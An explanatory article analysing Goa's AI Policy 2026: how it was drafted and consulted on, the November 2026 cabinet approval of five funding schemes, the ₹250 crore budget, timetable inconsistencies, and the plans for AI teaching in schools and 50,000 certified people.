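# The Goa AI Policy 2026 and its five schemes

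## Goa and the making of its AI policy

The Goa AI Policy 2026 sets out how the government of Goa, a small state on India's west coast, plans to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the state's schools, businesses and public offices, and to control how its own departments use it. The government opened a full draft to public comment on 4 May 2026 and launched the policy in October. The state cabinet approved it in November, together with five spending programmes. The approved policy is a separate document from the draft and may not include every measure in it.

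Goa is the smallest Indian state by area, at about 3,700 square kilometres, and had 1.46 million people at the 2011 census. It is rich by Indian standards. The state's Economic Survey for 2025–26, from Goa's Directorate of Planning, Statistics and Evaluation, put income per head at ₹619,624 in 2023–24 and state output at ₹112,525 crore (about 1.1 trillion rupees) in 2024–25. Tourism and hospitality bring in 16 per cent of state output and services as a whole 47 per cent, according to Business Standard's *Goa's AI leap* (2026). The Directorate counted 10.8 million visitors in 2025, around seven for every inhabitant. The technology industry is small by comparison. The Navhind Times' *Soon, all depts to have AI-powered chatbots to address consumer queries* (2025) reported about 350 small and medium IT companies in the state, of which about 25 worked purely on AI.

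The state has a working base of online services. Its GoaOnline portal offers more than 280 services from 41 departments and has 9.1 lakh registered users and 19.9 lakh transactions, according to the Government of Goa's *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026 (Draft)* (2026). That is just over two transactions per user over an unspecified period, so the figures are better evidence of reach than of regular use.

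### What a state policy can do

In an Indian state, a policy is a decision of the executive, meaning the chief minister and the other ministers sitting as a cabinet. Unlike a statute, it does not have to pass the state's Legislative Assembly. Article 162 of India's Constitution extends a state's executive power to the subjects on which its legislature can make laws. A policy can direct the government's own offices and set conditions on the government's money, but it cannot by itself create a criminal offence or fine a private company.

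The cabinet decides on the policy. The Department of Information Technology, Electronics and Communications (the IT Department) wrote the draft and is to run the policy. The government distributes the money through schemes, which are programmes with their own eligibility rules, benefits and budgets. A policy without schemes can go unused for some time. Goa has had a logistics and warehousing policy since 2023, for example, and the Directorate recorded the approval of a 2025 incentives scheme to put it into operation. Schemes can also be quite small, such as the four introduced under the Goa Startup Policy 2025 in November 2026, which pay between ₹20,000 and ₹1 lakh a year and will reach 130 startups, as The Navhind Times reported in *Four new schemes to give fillip to startups* (2026). Every grant and incentive in the AI draft also needed separate approval under the state's financial rules.

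The Government of Goa's draft would bind state departments, public companies and local councils, as well as anyone who takes a state grant, contract or concession for AI work. Private firms, colleges and individuals would come under it when they apply for its benefits or certificates. A much wider clause covers AI systems in "critical sectors" such as healthcare, tourism and utilities, with no mention of state money, and a clause on territory adds systems run from elsewhere that have substantial effects in Goa. The draft's penalties are limited to those a customer or grant-giver can impose, such as ending a contract, withholding payment, barring a supplier from tenders or claiming back a subsidy. It is hard to see how the state would use them against a private hotel that has no contract with it.

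Goa has even less power over online platforms. The IT Department acknowledged in the draft that direct regulation of private platforms "is a Central Government competence", and planned to send them advisories and removal requests. It also planned a directive by 2027 with "specific obligations" for platforms operating in Goa. If the department is right about who regulates platforms, the directive could do little more than request compliance.

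The state's IT minister, Rohan Khaunte, faced the same limit in April 2026 with another proposal, which would restrict social media for children under 16. The Goan reported in *AI draft policy to be out on May 4* (2026) that the state would send its recommendations to the national IT minister and seek amendments at the national level.

### The national framework

The IT Department aligned the draft with a long list of national documents, and three of them carry most of the weight.

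The IndiaAI Mission is the national government's programme for computing power, data, skills and AI startups. The government approved it in March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, according to its press office, the Press Information Bureau. The programme's best-known offer is a shared pool of more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. The bureau gave the price as ₹65 an hour. Goa's plans for training and computing power draw on this programme at several points.

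In 2025 the national government made the rules for applying the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act). The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a background paper, summarises the Act's main elements: organisations process personal data on the basis of consent, they owe duties to the people whose data they hold, and a Data Protection Board enforces compliance. Goa cannot relax these requirements, and the draft defines the Act as "the binding legal floor" for state bodies and their suppliers.

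The India AI Governance Guidelines, by contrast, are advisory. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the engineering institute IIT Madras wrote them for the national IT ministry. They consist of seven principles, recommendations under six headings, an action plan, and practical guidance for companies and regulators. In the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), the ministry's senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, described the approach as "using existing legislation wherever possible". The committee also advised regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary. Goa's draft requires the state's own bodies to have an approved risk assessment before a high-risk system goes into service, but it places few requirements on private developers who do no work for the state.

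The draft dates these Guidelines to February 2026 each time it cites them, but the ministry unveiled them on 5 November 2025, the date of the official release. (Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology released AI governance guidelines* gives 4 November.) The error probably came from the national government. The Press Information Bureau's background paper is dated 15 February 2026 and describes the Guidelines as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026", a conference that New Delhi hosted that month. The wrong date does not affect the substance, but it remained uncorrected after the consultations of March and April.

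### From the Goa AI Mission to a draft

Chief Minister Pramod Sawant launched Goa's earlier AI programme, the Goa AI Mission 2027, on 14 July 2025, after three or four hours of discussion among officials, local IT professionals and startup founders. The Navhind Times reported that chatbots would take over 240 services on GoaOnline, and that the founders asked for capital, supportive policies and infrastructure. The IT Department later wrote in the draft that the state cabinet had approved the Mission, but the newspaper's account of the launch mentions no cabinet decision. Khaunte wanted Goa "to be the first state to be ready for the AI-era" (The Week, *Govt IT stakeholders discuss roadmap for Goa AI Mission 2027*, 2025), and Sawant expected results within six months.

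The Mission included a dedicated AI policy and an advisory council from the start, according to IBEF's *Goa government rolls out artificial intelligence (AI) Mission 2027* (2025). Storyboard18's *Goa bets on AI future with mission 2027, council and chatbot rollout* (2025) reported that the proposed council would lead the drafting. Instead, the IT Department prepared the draft, under which the council would oversee the policy.

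Also in 2025, the department held an online session with Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that the IndiaAI Mission had picked to build a "sovereign" model, developed in India and under Indian control. Sarvam showed its products and offered to help with policy research, to set up a centre of excellence and to develop AI services for citizens jointly with the state, according to the Government of Goa's *Goa AI Mission 2027 Attracts Support from Sarvam AI*. This made Sarvam both an adviser on the policy and a possible supplier under it, which is fairly common in a field with few Indian model developers. The dual role is relevant to the consultation of March 2026, which Sarvam also attended.

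The six months that Sawant had mentioned ended in January 2026. The Directorate listed modest achievements for the Mission: a workshop, a hackathon (a short programming contest) and a new chatbot on GoaOnline. The workshop brought senior officials of the IndiaAI Mission and the national language translation programme to meet Goa's heads of department, according to the Government of Goa's *AI For Governance and Social Impact*.

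Work on the policy became public on 5 March 2026, when Khaunte chaired a meeting in Panaji, the state capital. The IT Department had already circulated a first draft. Goa Plus News' *DITEC initiates stakeholder meet to deliberate on formulation of AI Policy* (2026), which carries the government's press note, lists the participants, including officials, educators, the Goa Technology Association, two business chambers (GCCI and ASSOCHAM) and a consultant from Grant Thornton. People from Sarvam AI and the IndiaAI Mission joined online. The list includes no civil liberties group, trade union or consumer body.

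Eight days later the subject reached the Legislative Assembly, where Aleixo Lourenco, an independent member, moved a private member's resolution (a motion from a legislator who is not a minister). Khaunte's reply covered much of what the draft would later contain: AI as a school subject, support for startups, a language model for Konkani (Goa's official language), and an index of how ready each department was for AI. The Goan's *Govt drafting AI Policy 2026; focus on AI in schools* (2026) and *Govt moves to position State as AI innovation hub* also reported plans for a centre of excellence. According to ThePrint's *Goa govt to roll out AI, deep-tech policy in 100 days* (2026), Khaunte said the government would notify (officially publish) an "AI and deep-tech policy" within 100 days, a period that ended on 21 June.

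On 7 April the department took a revised draft to the Goa Technology Association. Goa Plus News' *Goa advances AI Mission under Rohan Khaunte as policy draft takes shape* (2026) reported that the draft incorporated 57 suggestions from industry bodies, the Education Department and the IndiaAI Mission. The Goan's *Govt tweaks AI policy ahead of 100-day deadline* (2026) reported that startups at the meeting were worried about implementation and the lack of clear support, and asked for infrastructure, funding and a defined route for selling AI to the government. The published draft includes such a route, from a hackathon problem through a paid pilot to full adoption. It fixes a few sums, such as ₹10 crore for each centre of excellence, but leaves the amounts for most budget lines until formal notification.

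### Fifteen days for comment

Khaunte had promised the Assembly a notified policy within 100 days. On 29 April he released a draft, which the government's press note, in Goa Plus News' *Rohan Khaunte opens Goa's Draft AI Policy for public feedback* (2026), presented as fulfilling that promise in 50 days. He told reporters the same day that the final policy would still come within the 100 days, The Goan reported. It was launched on 22 October, 223 days after his statement in the Assembly.

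The draft went online on 4 May, and the department invited comments by email from citizens, companies, academic institutions and civil society. The announcements differ on when the comment period began. Goa Plus News' *Goa charts its AI ambitions, opens draft policy for public feedback* (2026) gave a period of 15 days from the release, which would end on 19 May. The Government of Goa's formal *Public Notice* (2026) is dated 30 April and allows 15 days "from the date of publication of this notice". If the department published the notice that day, comments closed on 15 May, and the public had only 11 days to respond to the text.

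Two Goan newspapers responded to the draft in editorials. The Goan's *Goa's draft AI policy* (2026) praised the attention to Konkani and to coastal industries, called many of the targets overambitious, and warned that AI services could become a barrier for people with little digital access. It asked for regular audits, clear lines of responsibility, and an advisory council independent enough to question decisions. The draft already provided for yearly outside audits of high-risk systems. However, under the draft, the chief minister or another minister chairs the council, the IT minister is deputy, and the secretaries of six departments are among the members. Industry, startups and universities also have seats, but such a body is poorly placed to challenge the government.

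The Navhind Times editorial *AI policy* (2026) focused on the government's own use of AI. It called for departments to disclose where they use AI, whether it makes decisions or only assists with them, what data it draws on and what safeguards apply. It also called for human oversight and a right to appeal. The draft policy requires human review and an explanation for any adverse administrative decision that involves AI, and it adds a complaints channel, but it does not include a right of appeal. Departments would file the documentation of high-risk systems with the IT Department. The public would get a yearly report with a summary of the risks, but not a list of the systems in use.

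The editorial also doubted that enough people were paying attention, and 15 days is short for a document of more than 40 pages. The IT Department seems to have agreed that it was short, because the draft committed to 45 to 60 days of public consultation on each of three later documents that would fill in the policy's detail, namely an ethics framework, a code for responsible AI and the schedule that sorts AI systems by risk. The 100-day promise partly explains the shorter period for the policy. A 45-day consultation starting on 4 May would have ended on 18 June, three days before the deadline, and a 60-day one would have overrun it. However, the government missed the deadline by four months, so it had time for the longer consultation.

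## The November 2026 cabinet decision, the five schemes and the budget

The Goa cabinet approved the Goa AI Policy 2026 and five schemes proposed by the IT Department on 20 November 2026. The details come from a press release issued that day from Porvorim, where the state's ministers have their offices. Business Standard published it as *Goa Cabinet approves Goa AI Policy 2026 and five flagship schemes* (2026), with an advertorial disclaimer and a note that none of the newspaper's journalists had worked on it. The release is good evidence of what the cabinet decided and what the schemes are called, but its claims about progress need more caution.

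At the briefing after the meeting, Chief Minister Pramod Sawant said that AI training would cover all levels and include school and college students. IT minister Rohan Khaunte called the approval "a step towards advancing the Goa AI Mission 2027" and counted Goa among the few states that had "delivered real schemes on the ground". That claim was premature, because the cabinet had sanctioned the schemes only that day and, by Khaunte's account, the first ₹10 crore would follow over the next quarter.

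The government had already unveiled the policy on 22 October, at the Goa AI Tech Conclave. Hindustan Times' *Goa launches AI Policy 2026* (2026) reported the launch four days later, and on 5 November Business Standard described its benefits, including free assessments for small firms. Formally, the policy remained a proposal from one department for 29 days.

The same department's previous policy went to the cabinet first. The cabinet approved the Goa Startup Policy 2025 on 10 August 2025 and the rollout followed in October, according to *Goa State MSME Policy 2026* (2026), a reference document from the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India (ICAI). The AI policy may have gone to the public first because of the date of the conclave.

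The cabinet seems to have approved much the same policy as the one launched in October. Accounts of both events include a total of ₹250 crore, AI labs in up to 50 government schools and a goal of 50,000 trained people by 2030. The number of small firms also matches, with up to 600 in the October version and at least 200 a year in November, which comes to 600 over three years.

The cabinet approved the policy 252 days after Khaunte promised, as ThePrint reported, to notify it within 100 days. Approval did not fulfil that promise, because notification is a separate step. The press release gives no date for notification, from which the draft counted the policy's three years.

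### The five schemes

Along with the schemes, the cabinet approved a budget split of 60 per cent for training and capacity building, 20 per cent for startup promotion and support, and 20 per cent for infrastructure. The press release gives no rupee figure for any single scheme. Two of the three shares each cover two schemes.

| Scheme | Beneficiaries | Purpose | Share of the outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
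| AI Ready Goa Scheme | School and college students, teachers | Teach the basics of AI in schools, set up school labs, train 500 teachers and build a network of 100 AI coaches | 60 per cent, apparently shared with the Konkani scheme |
| Konkani AI & Research Excellence Scheme | Konkani speakers and researchers, by implication | Develop and release a Konkani language model, with speech and translation tools, through BHASHINI, the national translation programme | Apparently within the same 60 per cent |
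| Udyam AI Scheme | Micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), at least 200 a year | Help small firms find uses for AI, prepare for data protection law and put systems into operation | 20 per cent, shared with the startup scheme |
| Goa AI Startup & Innovation Promotion Scheme | AI startups, MSMEs, research-led enterprises and technology firms | Support new products through incubation, prototyping and government challenges, and develop the Goa AI Lab as a shared workspace | Within the same 20 per cent |
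| Goa AI Infrastructure & Compute Access Scheme | Public bodies, for up to a tenth of the capacity; also startups and researchers, under the draft | Arrange access to computing power equal to about 100 GPUs through outside partners | 20 per cent |

Khaunte described the 60 per cent as money for "AI skilling and grassroots capacity building", but it probably also has to fund the Konkani scheme. The press release in Business Standard introduces that scheme and AI Ready Goa together under the 60 per cent, and the other three schemes account for the remaining 40. The Konkani scheme must therefore draw on the training share or get no money from this outlay. How the two schemes divide the 60 per cent is unknown. Their shares could differ greatly, since building a language model and training teachers have very different costs.

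It is also unclear which scheme would fund the research centres. The Konkani scheme's full title includes "Centers of Excellence", but the startup scheme also offers support through centres for particular sectors. The Government of Goa's draft priced three such centres at ₹10 crore each over five years. If spending were even, they would cost ₹18 crore in the first three years. That is 12 per cent of the ₹150 crore that the training and Konkani schemes would have between them, and 36 per cent of the ₹50 crore for the two business schemes.

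The ₹50 crore for business looks tight. The draft offered each small firm a subsidy of up to ₹10 lakh for AI equipment and software. If 200 firms a year took the maximum, the subsidy alone would cost ₹60 crore over three years. The cabinet's version offers "outcome-linked AI deployment assistance" without specifying an amount, so the department may have reduced the subsidy or dropped it.

The largest gap is in the safeguards. The draft listed eight budget lines, including staff for a new AI authority, risk assessments and audits of government systems, and a response to deepfakes (AI-made or altered media that misrepresent real people or events). The press note of 30 April, Government of Goa's *IT Department Releases Draft AI Policy* (2026), also listed governance as an area of focus. The cabinet's three shares add up to 100 per cent, with none set aside for this work. The infrastructure scheme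 might cover a little of it, because its full title mentions a "sandbox" (a controlled setting for trials) and a data exchange. Departments could also pay from their ordinary budgets. But auditors and police investigators cost money every year, and the November announcement mentions neither.

The five AI schemes are separate from the four startup schemes that The Navhind Times reported on 6 November, which belong to the Goa Startup Policy 2025 and are far smaller. If all 130 startups received the top payment of ₹1 lakh, the cost would be ₹1.3 crore a year.

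### The ₹250 crore

Business Standard reported on 5 November that the policy has an outlay of around ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) over three years. Of this, ₹50 crore is for FY27, the Indian financial year from April 2026 to March 2027. That leaves about ₹200 crore for FY28 and FY29, an average of about ₹100 crore a year.

When the cabinet met on 20 November, only 131 days of FY27, the first year, remained, or 36 per cent. Khaunte then gave a much lower figure of ₹10 crore for "the next one quarter", with 60 per cent for training and the rest for infrastructure and startups. He may have meant the three months from the cabinet meeting or the calendar quarter from January to March, both of which fall inside FY27.

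Khaunte did not explain what would happen to the other ₹40 crore. The government could release more before the end of March or carry the money over into later years. It probably spent little of the money before November, because the schemes did not yet have cabinet approval. Goa seems likely to spend well under ₹50 crore on the policy in FY27.

New schemes normally start slowly because they need application forms and selection committees before they can pay anyone, but this makes spending targets harder to meet in later years. If the state spends only ₹10 crore by March 2027, it must spend the other ₹240 crore in eight quarters to use the full outlay. That is ₹30 crore a quarter, three times the opening rate.

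The source of the money is also a little unclear. Khaunte said the ₹250 crore had been allocated "under the Innovation Fund". The draft contained an Industry-Sponsored Research and Innovation Fund, but it was narrower, with the state matching companies' investments in applied research. Since the sum equals the policy's total outlay, Khaunte was probably talking about the whole programme. If the fund also pays for other work, the five schemes will get less than ₹250 crore.

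The three-year outlay is only a plan, because the Legislative Assembly authorises spending one year at a time. The government cannot draw on the Consolidated Fund, the state's main account, without that authority. The ₹200 crore for FY28 and FY29 depends on budgets the Assembly has not yet passed. The present Assembly's five-year term ends in March 2027, so a newly elected one will decide on most of the money.

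The sums are small for the state. In September 2026 the government authorised an extra ₹1,061.15 crore from the Consolidated Fund for the current year, according to Herald Goa's *Goa Government Approves ₹1,061 Crore Additional Allocation for 2026-27* (2026). The first-year AI outlay of ₹50 crore equals 4.7 per cent of that extra allocation. It is about 0.2 per cent of the full budget, assuming the government spends between a fifth and a quarter of the state's output in a year.

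The full ₹250 crore comes to roughly ₹1,700 a person over three years, based on the 2011 census population. Goa can afford this. It is less clear that the IT Department can set up five schemes quickly enough to use the money, given that the policy took more than eight months to get from the March meeting on a first draft to cabinet approval.

### From approval to payment

The Government of Goa's draft left some amounts blank, and the Finance Department would set them in separate orders after consulting the IT Department. Each scheme, grant and incentive would need separate approval from the "Competent Financial Authority", meaning whoever has the power under the Goa Financial Rules to sanction a sum of that size.

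The IT Department would prepare a statement of what each programme needed in each phase. The statement would be part of a State AI Action Plan, due within six months of notification, which would also contain the detailed performance targets.

Other departments, such as health or fisheries, would request money for AI systems within their own budgets. The requests would go to the advisory council and then to the Finance Department as part of the annual budget. Departments could also use national programmes such as the IndiaAI Mission. The state's total spending on AI could therefore exceed ₹250 crore, and it will be hard to add up because much of it would be in separate departments' accounts.

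The cabinet has approved the five schemes and decided how to divide the money among three purposes. It is less clear whether this decision also provides the separate financial approval that the draft required, or whether the Finance Department must still issue an order for each scheme. The difference matters to a small firm or college that wants to apply, because the November announcement does not include the eligibility rules, the size of the grant or the closing date.

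The Finance Department could have to plan second-year spending, which should roughly double, before it has the statement of what each programme needs. If the government had notified the policy on the day of the cabinet meeting, the Action Plan would be due by 20 May 2027, seven weeks after FY28 begins. The IT Department can avoid this problem by finishing the plan early.

Under the draft, the deepfake budget estimates were to reach the Finance Department no later than "the Union Budget cycle following Policy notification". The Union Budget is the national government's budget, normally presented on 1 February. A notification in late 2026 would make the estimates due months before the plan that is supposed to contain them. The drafters may have meant the state budget.

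### The timetable

The draft divided the work into four phases, from April 2026 to March 2029.

| Phase | Period in the draft | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | April to December 2026 | Set up the Goa AI Authority, publish rules for sorting AI systems by risk and for buying them, begin risk assessments |
| 2. Controls and pilots | January 2026 to March 2027 | Open the first trials in tourism, health and fisheries, create a catalogue of state data, train senior and purchasing officials |
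| 3. Scale and assurance | April 2027 to March 2028 | Publish the ethics framework, appoint a panel of outside auditors, open the research centres, use the Konkani model in public services |
| 4. Maturity | April 2028 to March 2029 | Publish yearly reports, review the policy, bring about 100 GPUs into operation |

Phase 1 began before the public had seen the policy. Its most specific deadline was September 2026, when the schedule that sorts systems by risk was due and the process for AI Impact Assessments (the draft's name for risk assessments of high-risk government systems) was to be running. That deadline passed three weeks before the launch and seven weeks before the cabinet approved the policy.

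The IT Department could have prepared both documents in advance, but the risk schedule must first go through the promised 45 to 60 days of public consultation. If that consultation opened on the day of the cabinet meeting, it would close between 4 and 19 January 2027, after the end of Phase 1. The risk schedule could be on time only if the consultation began before the cabinet approved the policy.

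As printed, Phase 2 starts in January 2026, three months before Phase 1. The drafters almost certainly meant January 2027. The phase would then last three months, in which the state is supposed to open trials in three sectors, build a working data catalogue and train its officials. Those months fall in an election season and, if Khaunte meant the calendar quarter, the state would have ₹10 crore for all five schemes.

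Under the draft, the policy would remain in force for three years from notification, unless the government replaced it sooner. The cabinet approved it on 20 November 2026, so the three years cannot end before late November 2029. The funding and the fourth phase both end in March 2029, which would leave the policy in force for more than seven months without a budget or a programme of work.

Several of the draft's commitments run past even the later of those dates:

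- The target of 50,000 certified people is for 2030, although the draft lists it under a phase that ends in March 2029.
- Outside evaluators would examine the main programmes in Year 2 and Year 4 of a three-year policy.
- The clause on validity puts the reviews in 2028 and 2029, while the timetable puts them in 2028 and 2030.
- The research centres would receive money over five years, and some AI companies would get tax refunds for seven.

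These mismatches seem to come from an earlier version of the policy, or at least of its targets, that ran to 2030. The draft describes the opening of the three research centres by 2028 as "accelerated from 2030", and a plan running to 2030 would explain the evaluation in Year 4, the review in 2030 and the five-year funding. If so, the department shortened the policy to three years and brought some dates forward without correcting the rest. The toolkit for buying AI systems also seems to have been only partly revised, since its deadline is 2029 in one part of the draft and 2027 in two others.

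A successor policy could take over the unfinished commitments, and the draft provided for work on one to begin in 2029. But if the current policy lapses that year, nothing in it will oblige the government of 2030 to count the certified people or pay for the Year 4 evaluation. Nobody has a claim if a training target is dropped, so it is less safe than the tax refunds, where a company that has signed a seven-year agreement would have a claim of its own.

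Almost all the dates the government has made public since October match the draft's, including the three-year horizon, the start in FY27 and the 2030 target. The only visible change concerns schools. The draft set the 2027–28 school year as the deadline for making AI a compulsory subject in Classes VI to XII, but Business Standard reported in November that training would begin from that year, and the cabinet announcement refers to a "phased introduction".

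Neither account gives a new date for the risk schedule or the impact assessments. The September 2026 deadline had passed by the time the cabinet approved the policy in November, so either the IT Department replaced that date or the cabinet approved an expired deadline.

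## AI in schools and the target of 50,000 certified people

As part of the training plan, the Government of Goa's draft would make the fundamentals of AI a compulsory subject in Classes VI to XII, roughly ages 11 to 18, from the 2027–28 school year. Goa has started the school year in April for most of these classes since 2025, which leaves about four and a half months between the cabinet's approval and the first lessons. The government has more recently promised a phased introduction, which is easier to achieve because schools could begin with one or two classes and add the rest as teachers and textbooks become available.

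A compulsory subject needs a syllabus, hours in the timetable and assessment. The IT Department tied the subject to the National Curriculum Framework 2023, the national guidance on what schools should teach, and promised teaching material in Konkani, Marathi, Hindi and English. It did not set the hours or mention an examination. The draft promised "responsible officers" for each part of the policy but named none for training. The Education Department, which did not write the policy, would do most of the work in schools.

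In 2021 Goa began Coding and Robotics Education in Schools (CARES), a scheme for Classes VI to VIII in government and state-aided schools. The computer teachers who run those lessons are the obvious people to teach AI as well. Schools would have less to build on in Classes IX to XII, which CARES does not cover. The draft does not mention CARES, although it warns several times against duplicating existing work.

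The idea met little resistance in the Legislative Assembly. Aleixo Lourenco's resolution of March 2026, published as the Goa Legislative Assembly's *Comprehensive Goa State Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Tech Policy* (2026), called for an AI curriculum in schools, skill programmes and a budget, and its aims included jobs for young Goans. The Goan reported that IT minister Rohan Khaunte replied by promising school laboratories and training for teachers. Teachers had less opportunity to object, since no trade union attended the department's consultation meeting that month.

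### Laboratories and teachers

The draft committed the state to opening AI laboratories in 50 government schools. Business Standard reported the number in the launched policy as "up to 50", so the state could open fewer and still meet the commitment.

Most of Goa's several hundred government schools are small primary schools that stop at Class IV and would not teach the subject. Only about 80 are high schools, and 50 laboratories would cover more than half of them. But most Goan pupils in the higher classes attend privately run schools that receive state grants. A laboratory programme for government schools leaves these pupils out, even though the compulsory subject would presumably apply to them.

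The laboratories would build on the Atal Tinkering Labs, a national programme of school workshops for electronics and design. The draft also relies on two data and AI laboratories that the IndiaAI Mission is funding in Goa's industrial training institutes and polytechnics.

Under the draft, every AI laboratory, including those in schools, would have to show each year that companies had adopted a minimum number of its projects. Laboratories that fell short would face a review and could lose resources. The rule may suit a university research centre, but it makes little sense for a school laboratory where 12-year-olds learn what a training set is. A school under pressure to meet it would have good reason to give the equipment to a few strong students and neglect everyone else. The IT Department should exempt schools from the condition if it has not already done so.

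The draft set a target of training 500 teachers by 2027. A little over 400 schools in Goa teach Class VI and above, so the target allows for little more than one trained teacher per school. That might be just enough for a school with two sections in each of Classes VI to X. If each section had two AI lessons a week, the school would need 20 lessons a week, and one teacher could give them all if they taught almost nothing else. The school would have no cover if that teacher fell ill or transferred, and larger schools would need a second teacher.

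Three bodies would do the training: the engineering institute IIT Goa, the State Institute of Education, and NPTEL, which offers free online courses from India's leading engineering institutes. The draft gives no length for the course. It mentions that the Department of Higher Education has already trained some teachers in AI, but doesn't give the number. The deadline is loose, because a teacher trained in December 2027 would count towards the target but would have taught the first eight months of the school year without the training.

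The draft calls for a network of 100 AI coaches recruited from the 500 trained teachers. It also describes the coaches as industry experts, which schoolteachers normally are not, so the draft may have merged two separate ideas. If the coaches are teachers, the state would take a fifth of its trained staff out of the classroom for part of the week, just as the subject becomes compulsory.

Pupils would use AI as well as study it. The draft planned personalised learning software for government schools, in Konkani and English. It also planned subsidised access to commercial AI tools for school and college students, and named Google's Gemini and Anthropic's models. It would ban software that claims to read pupils' emotions. The DPDP Act treats everyone under 18 as a child and generally requires a parent's verifiable consent before a company processes a child's data. The state would therefore have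 to arrange consent for most of the pupils who use these tools, and the training plan does not cover how.

### Graduates and fellowships

In March 2026 Khaunte told the Assembly that every technical graduate in Goa should be "AI-ready" by 2028, The Goan reported. In the draft this became "AI-certified", with a target of 100 per cent. The IT Department did not define "AI-ready", "AI-certified" or "technical graduate". The last could mean only engineers, or it could include science students and polytechnic diploma holders.

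The draft recommends AI content in all undergraduate science and technology degrees from 2027–28. An engineering student who begins a four-year degree that year will not graduate until 2031. Students who graduate in 2028 will have had the new content for one year at most, so their certificates will have to come from a short additional course.

The Goa State Higher Education Council would issue the recommendation to colleges as a formal directive, and colleges would report to the IT Department each year on compliance. This may work for colleges affiliated to Goa University, but the directive is much less likely to bind IIT Goa and NIT Goa, which are national institutes, or BITS Pilani, a private university with a campus in the state. These institutions produce many of Goa's engineers, and the state cannot reach 100 per cent without their cooperation.

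The draft's support for advanced students is modest:

- 50 undergraduates and 50 postgraduates a year for three years, or 300 students in all, whom the state would put forward for the IndiaAI Mission's FutureSkills programme.
- 10 PhD fellowships a year through IIT Goa and NIT Goa.
- A Goa AI Scholarship Fund for "meritorious students", with no amount or number of awards.

Ten fellowships would cost only about ₹44 lakh a year before research expenses, at the national rate for junior research fellows of ₹37,000 a month. A doctorate usually takes four years or more, so even the first fellows would not have finished when the policy's funding ends in March 2029. Unless the state commits money beyond that date, students would be taking a considerable risk by accepting. Judging by its name, the Konkani AI & Research Excellence Scheme might cover the fellowships, but the government has not announced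 their terms.

### AI Ready Goa

AI Ready Goa has the largest numerical target in the plan. In the draft, it was a programme for working people that aimed to produce 50,000 "AI-certified professionals" by 2030. Its delivery partners would be NASSCOM (the Indian technology industry's association), NIELIT (a national training institute for electronics and computing) and private online education companies. The draft also planned separate courses for fishing communities, farm workers, health staff and tourism gig workers.

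The cabinet's scheme has the same name but concentrates on schools and teachers. It may still take adults, because Chief Minister Pramod Sawant promised training at all levels, but the government has not published the rules on who can enrol, what they would pay or who would issue the certificate.

The shift towards students could change who counts towards the target of 50,000. Business Standard described the target as 50,000 certified "persons", instead of the draft's "professionals". Nearly 19,000 pupils sit the state's Class X examination each year. If the government certified two-thirds of them each year from 2027 to 2030, it would reach 50,000 without training any working adults.

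### What a certificate would show

The draft has a long annexe of definitions, but "AI-certified" is not among them. It uses the idea of certification for at least four groups:

| Group | Certificate in the draft | Deadline | What it would attest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government officers | YUVA AI for All, through the national training site for civil servants | 2027 | Completion of a named introductory course |
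| Technical graduates | "AI-certified" | 2028 | Not specified |
| AI Ready Goa participants | "AI-certified" | 2030 | Some topics listed, but no standard or test |
| Tourism workers | AI certification through the Goa Tourism Board | None | Not specified |

Only the officers have a named course, YUVA AI for All, which is a free online introduction from the IndiaAI Mission that takes about four and a half hours. It is a reasonable minimum for civil servants, and the government can require it as their employer. But the draft states the target as "100% of all departments", which could mean every officer or only some officers in every department.

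For AI Ready Goa, the IT Department listed topics for the training, including agentic AI (systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves), labelling data in Konkani, and recognising deepfakes. It wanted all its training programmes to give practical skills the same weight as theory and mathematics, so that graduates would be "immediately productive". This suggests a course of weeks or months. Yet the draft sets no minimum hours or examination, so the department could count everyone who finishes a four-and-a-half-hour introduction towards the target.

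The count could also include the same person several times. An engineering graduate who takes a government job might earn one certificate at college, a second as an officer and a third through AI Ready Goa. The draft does not specify whether the 50,000 are people or certificates, or whether the other groups count towards the total.

The target counts the certificates the state issues, which depends mostly on how easy they are to get. If the standard is low, reaching the target would mean almost nothing, but a high standard might make it unreachable. The IT Department could fix this by publishing a syllabus, minimum hours and a pass mark for each level of certificate in the State AI Action Plan. It should also follow up a sample of participants a year later to see whether they use AI at work. The draft promised yearly targets for jobs created in the AI sector, which would be a better test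 of the policy's economic value, but gave no figures.

### Can Goa train 50,000 people?

The 2011 census counted about 577,000 workers in Goa, so training 50,000 of them would reach roughly one in 12. It would also produce about 143 certified people for each of the state's 350 or so IT companies. Most participants would therefore have to use their training in hotels, clinics, shops and offices, which calls for different courses from those a software company would want.

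From the cabinet's decision to the end of 2030, the state would have to certify about 1,000 people a month. This is quite feasible with a short online course, but harder with in-person teaching. If the 100 coaches did all the in-person teaching, each would have to train 500 people, or about 125 a year, in five groups of 25. A schoolteacher could manage five weekend workshops a year, but not five courses of several months each.

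The IT Department's recent practical training has been much smaller in scale. In August 2026 it completed a five-day drone course for 12 women, according to The Pioneer's *Goa completes first drone-skilling workshop for 12 women* (2026). The department plans to pay to train 100 women a year under the separate Goa Drone Didi Training Scheme, which was still awaiting approval. Drone training costs more per person than most AI courses because it needs aircraft and instructors, but the AI target is still more than 160 times the 300 pilots the department hopes to train over three years.

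Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The training share of the budget, ₹150 crore, is ₹30,000 for each of the 50,000 people. It must first cover the laboratories, the teachers and apparently the Konkani scheme, but a short online course costs very little. A course long enough to help someone change jobs, though, could easily use up what remains.

### Women and young people

The draft reserved places among the 50,000 for a "minimum 20% women and youth". This was a weak condition, because 10,000 young men would have satisfied it if the 20% was a combined share for both groups. The draft also did not define youth.

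The launched policy is clearer and more demanding. Business Standard reported that at least a quarter of those certified should be women and 30 per cent should be under 30. With a target of 50,000, that means at least 12,500 women and 15,000 people under 30, though women under 30 would count towards both.

A quarter of the certificates is still a low target for women, who made up about 27 per cent of Goa's workers in 2011. The target for young people may have no effect if the scheme mainly serves students, since nearly all of them are under 30. In that case, older workers would need a reserved share, and neither version of the policy is known to have one.

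## Support for small businesses, startups and AI companies

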